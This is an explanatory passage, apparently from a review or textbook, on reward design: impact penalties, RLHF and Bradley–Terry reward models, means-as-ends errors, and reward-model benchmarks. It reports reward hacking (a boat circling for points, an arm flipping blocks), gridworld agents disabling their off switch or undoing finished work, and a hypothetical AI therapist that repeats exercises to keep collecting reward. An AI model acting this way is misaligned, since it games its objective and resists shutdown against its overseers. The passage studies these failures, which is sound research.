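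A designer could defend the low penalties by saying that heavy ones would teach a beginner never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. The designer can also record the true penalty separately and train with a smaller one, raising it to the true value as the driving improves. Neither is possible if the designer adjusts a single set of weights until the car learns to drive, because those weights then reflect what helped the algorithm learn as well as what people want from a car.

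### Two classic loopholes

In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into things and catching fire, and scored more than human players without finishing the race. The following year, researchers at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to stack a red block on a blue one, rewarding it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

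Knox and colleagues dislike the term "reward hacking" for such cases because it implies the agent is at fault, when the agent has correctly optimised a flawed formula. They saw nothing as blatant in the driving papers, perhaps because trial and error had already removed it. To look for subtler loopholes, they suggest taking an observed trajectory, editing out only the bad behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour the designer wanted to prevent.

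### What an omitted good costs

The boat and the arm exploited features that the designers had chosen badly. A reward can also do damage when everything in it is worth having, because an agent can get more of what the reward includes by sacrificing things it leaves out.

Suppose the robot has ten minutes to divide between clearing the table and looking after the guest. The user's utility is the sum of the square roots of the two times, so each extra minute on a task adds less utility than the one before. At first the robot spends four minutes on each task and stands idle for two. The designer's proxy measures only the minutes spent clearing.

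| Minutes clearing (proxy) | Minutes with the guest | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The best division is five minutes each, with a utility of 4.47. The robot gets close to that at first by using its idle time. After that, every minute of clearing takes time away from the guest, and by the end the user is worse off than at the start. A designer who stopped watching at six minutes would conclude that the proxy works.

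*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this problem in general. In its model, a person's utility depends on several attributes of the world, and the robot's proxy depends on only some of them. Both functions are continuous and increase with each attribute they include. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The robot maximises the proxy.

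If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits provably ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something the proxy counts, and get a higher score. This may be harmless if the minimum isn't very bad.

Their main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for optimisation of any incomplete proxy to eventually bring utility down to any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.

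In the table example, utility can't fall below 3.16 because the floor is zero minutes. It can fall much further when the two goods, x and y, can be negative. Suppose their total is at most 10 and utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), which is −0.04 at (4, 4). If y has a floor of −5, the robot ends at (15, −5), where utility is −148. With a floor of −10, utility is about −22,000.

The losses also depend on the condition that trades get worse the further they go, because each extra unit of the counted good is worth less or uses up more of the other good. If utility were x + y, the robot could exchange one good for the other forever without loss, and moving from (4, 4) to (10, 0) would raise utility from 8 to 10. The theorem describes where optimisation ends, but not how soon the losses begin.

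Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. All four compete for users' limited attention. Optimising any two of these, such as revenue and engagement quality, raises total utility at first and then lowers it.

One remedy is to have the robot leave every omitted attribute as it was. In the table example, it would stop at six minutes of clearing and four with the guest, only 0.02 short of the best outcome. Another remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. This can't guarantee any gain if the robot may destroy a great deal of something omitted for a tiny increase in its score, because the only safe choice is then to switch it off at once. If the robot doesn't waste resources, a proxy made up of the attributes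 that matter most at the margin makes things better for a while. The person must know which attributes those are and revise the proxy before the world has changed too much.

### Penalising change

To leave omitted attributes alone, the robot needs some way to notice changes to things that nobody listed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty for changing the world:

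total reward = task reward − β × d(present state; baseline state)

The baseline is a state to compare with, d measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and β scales the penalty for that distance. The penalty should stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few steps, while still letting it break eggs to make an omelette.

A simple choice for d is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But once the robot breaks one plate, it can never return, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking a hundred more adds nothing. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the robot could have reached:

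d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(present; s), 0)

Here R(x; s) is the reachability of s from x. It is 1 if the robot is already in s, lower if getting there takes many steps, and 0 if getting there is impossible. Without discounting for time, it is the chance of ever reaching s.

Suppose each plate is either whole or broken, and the robot could reach every combination at the start. Breaking one plate puts half the states out of reach, for an undiscounted penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.875. Unlike the simpler measure, this penalty grows with the damage, but the tenth broken plate adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from people. This could correct the problem, but it would mean more work for the designer.

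Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by how well the agent could pursue other goals. They call the method attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, and for each one the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the return it could get on that reward by taking action a in state s and then doing its best. The penalty compares an action with doing nothing:

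penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 8 and 2 if it does nothing now. Carrying a plate carefully changes these values to 10, 7.5 and 2.1, a total change of 0.6. Dividing by the original total of 20 and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives a penalty of 0.02. Dropping the plate instead changes the values to 6, 4 and 2, for a penalty of 0.27.

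The auxiliary goals don't have to include the right one. In a small grid where the short route pushes a crate permanently into a corner, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated rewards were enough to keep the agent from doing this. They think this works because many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue several of them usually protects others too. They expect an agent that sees only part of its world to need auxiliary goals somewhat related to its task.

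*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of impact measures, treats relative reachability and attainable utility as cases of one formula, a weighted sum of the differences in value between the baseline and the present state. The values are how reachable states are in relative reachability, and the best returns on the auxiliary rewards in attainable utility.

### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can do as much harm as the choice of measure. The most obvious baseline is the robot's starting state, but the world also changes without the robot, sometimes irreversibly. Once the guest drinks her wine, the state with a half-full glass can't be restored, so a robot that compares everything with the start of the evening has a reason to keep the glass away from her.

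Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal equally fast with or without taking the sushi off the belt. Agents using either the relative reachability or the attainable utility penalty took the sushi when the baseline was the starting state. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 the unwanted one, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

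The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had never done anything. It avoids this problem because the guest would have drunk her wine anyway, but it can lead the robot to undo its own work. In another grid, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. With discounted relative reachability, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A table robot might likewise clear the dishes, collect its reward and put them back.

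Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that step. This stepwise baseline removes the reason to undo finished work, because the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes it. But comparing only the next state misses delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalized. Both groups therefore compare what would happen if the agent did nothing for some time after each option.

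Doing nothing may itself be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if the driver did nothing. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if a robot's arms go limp when it does nothing, it gets no penalty for dropping a stack of plates it is already carrying.

Designers also have to choose whether to penalise every change in the agent's abilities or only losses. Penalising only losses sounds better, because gaining an ability seems harmless. But if the agent is about to be switched off, disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost any goal. Turner and colleagues included this case among their five tests:

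| Method | Keeps the crate movable | Avoids the person | Leaves the off switch alone | Doesn't put the vase back | Doesn't block a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
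| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, all changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent in the last row has a perfect model of its world and looks nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off switch because it compared only the next step. In a simplified version of that test with γ = 0.996, disabling the switch gets a penalty of 1 under the one-step comparison, but would get 250 if compared with actually being shut down. Penalising gains also makes the agent slower to make changes that people would welcome.

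These grids are tiny, yet the exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which comes to 17 billion pairs even in the small table world. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β for each grid by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. Their experiments therefore show that a suitable β exists for these grids, but a designer without that measure would still have to find it. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and weakening it until the agent does something useful. In their grids, an agent with λ above 1 never goes to the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and the agent can then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal.

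### Preferences in an arranged room

A penalty for change treats the present arrangement of a room as worth keeping, whatever the reason for it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the arrangement as evidence. People have already acted in the room, so its state reflects what they want, including things they would never think to mention.

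Suppose a vase stands in a narrow passage that people have walked through 100 times. If they didn't care about the vase, they would have had a 5% chance of breaking it each time, and it would have survived with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If they cared enough never to break it, it would certainly have survived. An intact vase is therefore about 170 times as likely if they care.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm makes such inferences using Maximum Causal Entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve their preferences but don't always choose the best one. In small test environments, it inferred both which side effects to avoid and how people want things organised. A penalty for change can't get a robot to organise things the way people want, because it gives the robot no reason to improve on the arrangement it found.

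To infer what people want from the state of a room, a robot has to know what they have had time to do. If it assumed they had finished arranging the room, it might conclude from the dirty plates on the table that they like them there. Krakovna and colleagues also expect the method to cause interference, because it uses the starting state as its baseline. A robot that learned from a half-full glass that people want wine in their glasses might try to stop a guest from drinking it.

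### Disappointing or catastrophic

Researchers often judge an agent by how far it falls short of the best possible result, a gap they call regret. On the user's scale, the regret is 0.1 for taking the guest's glass, 0.6 for leaving the table alone, and 1 for breaking the plate. These numbers don't show that the user is better off with the robot in the first case and worse off in the last.

Regret can be larger for the better of two outcomes. Suppose one project could reach 100 with a perfect agent, would reach 20 without any agent, and reaches 40 with the agent its designers deploy. The regret is 60, although the agent has doubled the result. A second project could reach 25 with a perfect agent and would also reach 20 without any agent. Its regret is only 25 if the deployed agent reduces the result to 0.

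In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) replace the optimum with two other reference points. The first is baseline value, V∅, the expected return, measured by the designer's true preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse than this has done harm, but the harm may be as minor as knocking over a vase, so they need a second point to show how serious it is.

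That point is orthogonal value, V⊥, the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is a random trajectory that is statistically independent of the true reward and follows the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For any η (eta) between 0 and 1, a performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

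As long as the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, the largest η that satisfies this is the share of the distance between them that the agent has covered, starting from the baseline. In the table, the baseline is C, at 0.4. If a house with its contents scattered at random would score −1,000 on the same scale, breaking the plate would cover 0.04% of the distance. A robot that lowered the evening's score to −600 would cover 60%.

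In one example, Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values exactly. The world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, with one place that people want to be near and another that they want to avoid. People have already moved towards the good place and will keep doing so if nobody deploys an agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present position and 3.7 from further progress. A trajectory unrelated to people's preferences is equally likely to pass near either place, so the orthogonal value is 0.

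The worst possible outcome would be a poor substitute for orthogonal value, because it is what a capable agent would produce if it deliberately worked against people. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with agents that cause harm while pursuing something else. They illustrate the difference with a designer who is afraid of spiders and has spent a long time building a city in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. The worst outcome is a city of giant spiders, while a world of random blocks has neither the city nor the spiders.

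Marklund and colleagues argue that any sufficiently simple distribution would be a catastrophe for this designer. In the programming language Python, the part of the program that describes a uniformly random world of a billion blocks is 12 characters long. Describing a world with a decent city in it would almost certainly take more, so the simplest distribution shouldn't contain one. This argument is informal, and someone could invent a programming language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. They regard such languages as pathological, but leave open whether simple states are rarely desirable for some deeper reason.

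The definition applies to expected performance, averaged over the ways the agent could turn out. A design that matches the baseline nine times in ten and falls to orthogonal value once in ten is 0.1-catastrophic, and so is a design that always loses a tenth of the difference between the baseline and orthogonal value. Someone deciding whether to deploy either design would also want to know how the possible outcomes are spread around that average.

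## Learning the evaluation from people's comparisons

Someone who couldn't write a formula for how well a table has been cleared can usually watch two attempts and say which went better. To use such judgments, people compare pairs of results, and a network called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the results they prefer. The agent then trains on these scores, so people don't have to judge every attempt. Developers of chat programs do the same with pairs of answers to one prompt, and call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

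### From choices to scores

The developer first collects pairs and records which item people chose. The network then gives each item a score r, and a rule turns two scores into a predicted choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(first chosen) = exp(r₁) ÷ [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)]

Suppose the network scores a careful clearing of the table at 2.0 and a hasty one at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the rule predicts that people will choose the careful one 82% of the time. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

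Training lowers the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual choice. If the host chooses the careful clearing, the loss is −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.2. If the host chooses the hasty one, it is −ln 0.18 ≈ 1.7. Each choice pushes the gap between the two scores in its own direction, with a force equal to the probability the network gave to the other choice. When 82 people in 100 choose the careful clearing, 82 pushes of 0.18 balance 18 pushes of 0.82, and the gap settles at 1.5. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit equally well.

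Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought this method to large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Earlier researchers had also used rankings, mostly on small problems or with hand-picked features. The paper gives cleaning a table as one example of a task for which it is hard to write a reward.

Three processes ran at the same time. The agent practised, using the current reward model as its reward. A program picked pairs of clips from that practice, each one or two seconds long, and showed them to a person to choose between. The third process repeatedly refitted the reward model to all the choices so far, scoring each clip as the sum of the scores of its steps. The person could also call two clips equal, which counted as half a choice for each, or say that they couldn't compare them. The program discarded the pairs that the person couldn't compare,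 so the training data for a reward model trained this way has no record that some options can't be compared.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without that assumption, one wrong click on a pair with a gap of 10 adds 10 to the loss, as much as about 50 ordinary choices like the one above. With it, the predicted probability of either choice never exceeds 95%, and the same click adds 3.

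On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent improved on most of the seven games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also worked when there was no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

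People have to keep making comparisons while the agent learns. When the experimenters collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, one agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies were very long.

### What the choices leave open

Many reward functions can predict the same choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) determines which of them remain possible even with unlimited data, and whether that ambiguity matters.

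If people compare only whole episodes, we can't tell from their choices whether the reward includes potential-based bonuses, provided every starting state has the same potential. But such bonuses never change which policy is best. If people also compare parts of episodes, down to single steps, their choices determine the reward for every step that can occur.

That last result depends on people making mistakes. On the scale from the user's answers about gambles, taking the guest's glass (A) scored 0.9, leaving the table untouched (C) scored 0.4 and breaking a plate (D) scored 0. A user who never makes a mistake always picks A over C and C over D, and would do so wherever C's score fell between the other two. These choices give only a ranking, which isn't enough for the robot to decide which risks to take. A user who follows the Bradley–Terry rule on this scale picks A over C 62% of the time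 and C over D 60% of the time. The logarithms of those odds are 0.5 and 0.4, which are the differences between the scores.

Measuring the distances this way takes a lot of data. A developer would need about 3,400 answers on each pair to tell 62% from 60% with reasonable confidence. The answers also have to follow the assumed rule, and Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on it. If someone misclicks one time in ten no matter how far apart the options are, they will pick B over A as often as B over D. A learner would then infer distances from mistakes that contain no information about them.

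Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what people do, leaves more of the reward undetermined. Suppose a plate carried across a kitchen breaks one time in ten. A reward of +1 for a safe arrival and −9 for a breakage averages 0, and so does a reward of −1 for a safe arrival and +9 for a breakage. Anyone who acts on the average reward behaves the same way under both. In a kitchen with a softer floor, where only one plate in a hundred breaks, carrying the plate averages 0.9 under the first reward and −0.9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from behaviour can be almost arbitrary wherever the new environment works differently from the old one.

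Comparisons do better here, because a person who sees one clip with a whole plate and another with a broken one will immediately prefer the first. But they can't cover events that were impossible during training. If the training kitchen has no gas stove, the learned score for leaving the gas on depends on how the network generalises. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining sources of data with different gaps, or collecting data in several environments.

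### Wants and mistakes

All of these results assume that the learner knows how people turn their wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and blind spots. An observer can see the behaviour but not the reward function or the planner.

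If a host breaks a plate most weeks while washing up, several explanations predict that behaviour exactly, and watching for longer doesn't help to choose between them. The most natural is that the host wants whole plates and is clumsy. The host might also want nothing and go through these motions anyway, or want exactly these motions, breakages included, and carry them out perfectly. Or the host might hate every one of them and always choose the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

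Scientists usually deal with such an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, and the three odd ones add almost nothing beyond that, so their programs are close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the natural explanation adds little more than two minus signs to its program, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish what someone wants from the opposite.

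They argue that the natural reading is longer because it has to record the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Psychologists who asked people which choices in the Allais gambles were rational got different answers, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. This part of the argument is a conjecture with informal support. It also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the natural reading is the shortest.

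A natural reply is that a machine doesn't have to start without any assumptions about people. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann also make this point, and hope that a few modest assumptions about people will let a machine infer the rest from data. The Bradley–Terry rule is one such assumption. It holds that people tend to choose the option that is better by their own standards, and make more mistakes when the options are close. This rules out the host who always chooses the worst option, and the robot tasks show that the rule can work well in practice.

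But for the reply to work, its assumptions must exclude absurd readings and also produce a nearly right reward when they are only nearly right, since no simple rule describes people exactly.

### Means mistaken for ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a case in which it doesn't. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook more of them. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream. In the second case, they call health a terminal goal, something Alice wants for itself, and eating vegetables an instrumental goal, a means to it.

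Treating a means as an end can be a serious error, even though people do want robots to take useful steps. Marklund and colleagues showed this with a three-state example. In household terms, the states are an ordinary day, laying the table for a dinner party, and the dinner itself. On an ordinary day, the robot can try to arrange a dinner. It succeeds with probability ε (epsilon), and otherwise another ordinary day follows. Once it is laying the table, it can either start the dinner or go on laying the table. After the dinner, ordinary days return.

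An ordinary day has a reward of 0, laying the table has a reward of −1 because it is a chore, and the dinner has a reward of M. The robot aims for the highest average reward per step over the long run. Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. If the robot always moves on when it can, one round takes 100 ordinary days on average, one step of laying the table and one dinner. The rewards add up to 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

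Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives laying the table M/20, or 5, because a laid table is a good sign. Under this reward, moving on earns (5 + 100) ÷ 102 = 1.03 a step, while laying the table forever earns 5 a step. The robot therefore keeps laying the table and never serves dinner. Its true reward is −1 a step, the worst any policy can do.

An error much smaller than the 5 would have the same effect. Laying the table forever scores higher than making dinners once the proxy gives each table-laying step more than 0.99, which is under 1% of what it gives the dinner. The robot can lay the table at every step, while a dinner can take up at most one step in 102.

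Marklund and colleagues define the error as a mixture of reward and value:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

Value here means the total by which future rewards are expected to exceed the long-run average. If an ordinary day is set at 0, laying the table has a value of 97.06 and the dinner 99.03. Laying the table is almost as valuable as the dinner because the dinner comes next. With these numbers, the robot gets stuck once β is just over 2%. For any fixed β above 0, however small, the robot provably gets stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough.

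Learning from choices produces this mixture because people look ahead. Suppose the host compares two clips that both start on an ordinary day. One ends with the robot laying the table, and the other with another ordinary day. The host picks the first because a dinner will follow. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use, people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state. Standard training treats the choice as depending on the rewards alone. Since both clips start in the same state, training can fit the choice only by giving laying the table a higher reward than an ordinary day, by 97.06, the whole difference in value.

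Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the value plus a constant when there are unlimited comparisons of such one-step clips and those comparisons link all the states.

| What the robot does | True reward per step | Proxy with 5 for laying the table | Proxy learned from one-step clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves on whenever it can | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
| Lays the table forever | −1 | 5 | 97.06 |
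| Never tries to arrange a dinner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the reward learned from such clips, the robot can get stuck even when dinner is only a modest prize. For ε = 0.01, it gets stuck whenever M is above 1.01. Longer clips contain more real reward, so training on them reduces the share of value in the learned mixture. But in the example with M = 100, value's share has to fall to about 2% before the robot serves dinner.

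This case challenges the reply about modest assumptions. The host knows what she wants, correctly foresees what will follow, and makes errors exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry rule predicts. The learner's only mistake is assuming that she judged each clip by its contents. Even though the assumptions rule out a host who loves broken plates, the robot still does as badly as it could.

How often this happens outside a three-state example depends on the environment. According to Marklund and colleagues, it happens when the agent can't return often to high-reward states and can linger in states that have high value but a reward well below average. They prove that learned rewards can equal value in any Markov decision process, but their theorems about how badly the agent then does cover only the three-state example. They also expect the exact mixture to be too strict a description of real reward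 models.

In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, agents trained on a learned reward got stuck in two Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. In Private Eye, it walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

The same error can arise without human foresight. In one of the 2017 experiments, a program compared the clips using only the true reward within each one. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the reward model was nevertheless crediting behaviour that usually comes before high reward. The agents learned slightly better than with the true reward itself, which is the effect designers hope for when they add a bonus for progress. In the driving game Enduro, human judges gave similar help by rewarding any progress towards passing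 another car. The error can speed up learning in a task where the agent can't gain by lingering.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment starts with the patient resisting a compulsion for about a minute, then builds up. A reward model trained on therapists' choices might give reward for each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could collect more reward by repeating the first exercise forever. A provider would notice and fix that fault, but the reward model might contain others like it.

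A developer can avoid the trap in principle by treating the score learned from people's choices as advantage rather than reward. Advantage is how much worse an action is than the best one available. In the dinner example, starting the dinner has an advantage of 0 and laying the table again has −1.97, so lingering never raises the agent's total. Reward becomes advantage when a designer adds a bonus with the true value as its potential. According to Marklund and colleagues, W. Bradley Knox and co-authors showed in 2024 that the exact advantage preserves the best policies, but found that agents did poorly when the learned score only approximated it.

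### When people disagree

In the dinner example, the host and the learner had the same facts. Often, though, the person choosing knows something that the reward model never receives, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls hidden context. This is the reverse of the problem with a judge who sees only a photograph, where the judge is the one missing information. Suppose a user knows that the guest has gone home and prefers the clip in which the robot takes the glass. The next day the guest is in the garden, and the user prefers the clip in which the robot doesn't take it. The two pairs of clips may look identical to the network. The identity of the person choosing can also be hidden context, so disagreement between people raises the same difficulty.

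A single score has to combine these conflicting choices, and the Bradley–Terry rule combines them much as an election would. Suppose people compare every pair of options equally often. When the loss is at its minimum, the number of wins that the scores predict for each option equals the number it actually had. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so ranking the options by score is the same as ranking them by total wins. Ranking by total wins is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival that a voter places below it.

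Suppose 60% of hosts would most like the robot to leave the half-full glass, with taking it as their second choice and emptying it on the spot as their last. The other 40% worry about spills, so they rank taking it first, emptying it second, and leaving it last.

| Option | Beats "leave" | Beats "take" | Beats "empty" | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the glass | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0 |
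| Take the glass | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Empty the glass | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | −1.2 |

The robot takes the glass, although 60% of hosts would rather it didn't. The result depends on which options happened to be in the comparisons, and leaving the glass would have won if nobody had asked about emptying it. The developer also never chose the Borda count as a way to settle disputes between hosts, although one could defend taking the glass as a fair compromise because it is nobody's last choice.

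Counting wins also leaves out how much each person has at stake. Suppose nine guests in ten slightly prefer a salad with nuts and the tenth is allergic. The salad with nuts wins 90% of comparisons and scores 2.2 higher than the one without. If the nuts are worth 1 to each of the nine and −100 to the tenth, adding them lowers the average value per guest by 9.1.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of possible utilities for each option instead of a single number. A wide range can alert the developer to hidden context, and an agent can then avoid options with a bad lower end. For the salad, that would mean leaving out the nuts. According to the paper, hidden context also contributes to failures such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat program to break its rules. The paper doesn't settle when the estimated ranges are accurate. A 90–10 split on one pair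 could come from a lasting disagreement, or from ten people who share the same mild preference but sometimes choose differently. The split also doesn't show how ill the tenth guest would be.

### How accurate reward models are

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs where one answer is clearly better and count how often it scores that answer higher. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used test of this kind for language, with 2,985 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety. Its scores soon became hard to interpret. The best of five reward models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) scored 95.0 on it, and the developers of another reward model had to remove 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the test's prompts.

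*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions that people had asked chat programs, and the researchers checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests. In most domains the reward model must pick the one good answer from four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two answers.

| Domain | Prompts | What separates good answers from bad | Leading model's score |
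|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Correct result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as it should | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Stays on the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | 81.2 |

The ties domain tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good answers when a program is asked to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.6 for green and 1.0 for brown would pass. Scores of 3.0, 1.2 and 1.0 would fail despite ranking the answers in the same order, and training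 on them would teach a program to say "red" almost every time.

The leading model in those 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1. Models typically scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect small differences in content without being biased by style, according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026). *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that an older Skywork model scored 64.7 overall and 49.3 on the hardest level, about the same as random guessing. A later model of the same size, trained with a set of 40 million preference pairs, scored 96.0 overall and 93.5 on the hardest level.

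These tests use questions with clearly right or wrong answers, which Malik and colleagues chose partly because preferences are subjective. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles people who disagree. It also doesn't rule out social bias, as the title *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* indicates.

Whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the finished system depends on how the developer uses the model. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt, on maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87.

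Benchmark scores are much more weakly linked to the results of training. The same language model was trained separately with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all raised the average to roughly 60. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training.

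Malik and colleagues cite work by Noam Razin and others showing that training depends on the spread of a reward model's scores as well as on whether it ranks answers correctly. A reward model that scores every answer between 2.00 and 2.01 may rank them perfectly and still give the learning algorithm very little signal.

Malik and colleagues found that the reward model's origins had a larger effect. When it was built from a different base model than the language model being trained, results dropped sharply, and some of the benchmark's highest-scoring reward models barely helped. For this kind of training, they therefore advise developers to repeat the top-ranked reward model's training recipe on the model they are using instead of downloading the reward model itself. No accuracy test measures how far a developer can then push the training before the scores become meaningless.

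## Using language and vision models as judges

A developer who trains a reward model on comparisons of table-clearing attempts has to collect new comparisons before the robot can learn to vacuum. Developers can avoid this step by using a large pretrained model, which can already process pictures and sentences. The developer gives the model an instruction, such as "clear the table but leave the guest's glass", and a record of what the robot did, then uses the model's answer as the score. The judge is usually a vision-language model for robots and a language model for written answers and software agents.

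### What goes in and what comes out

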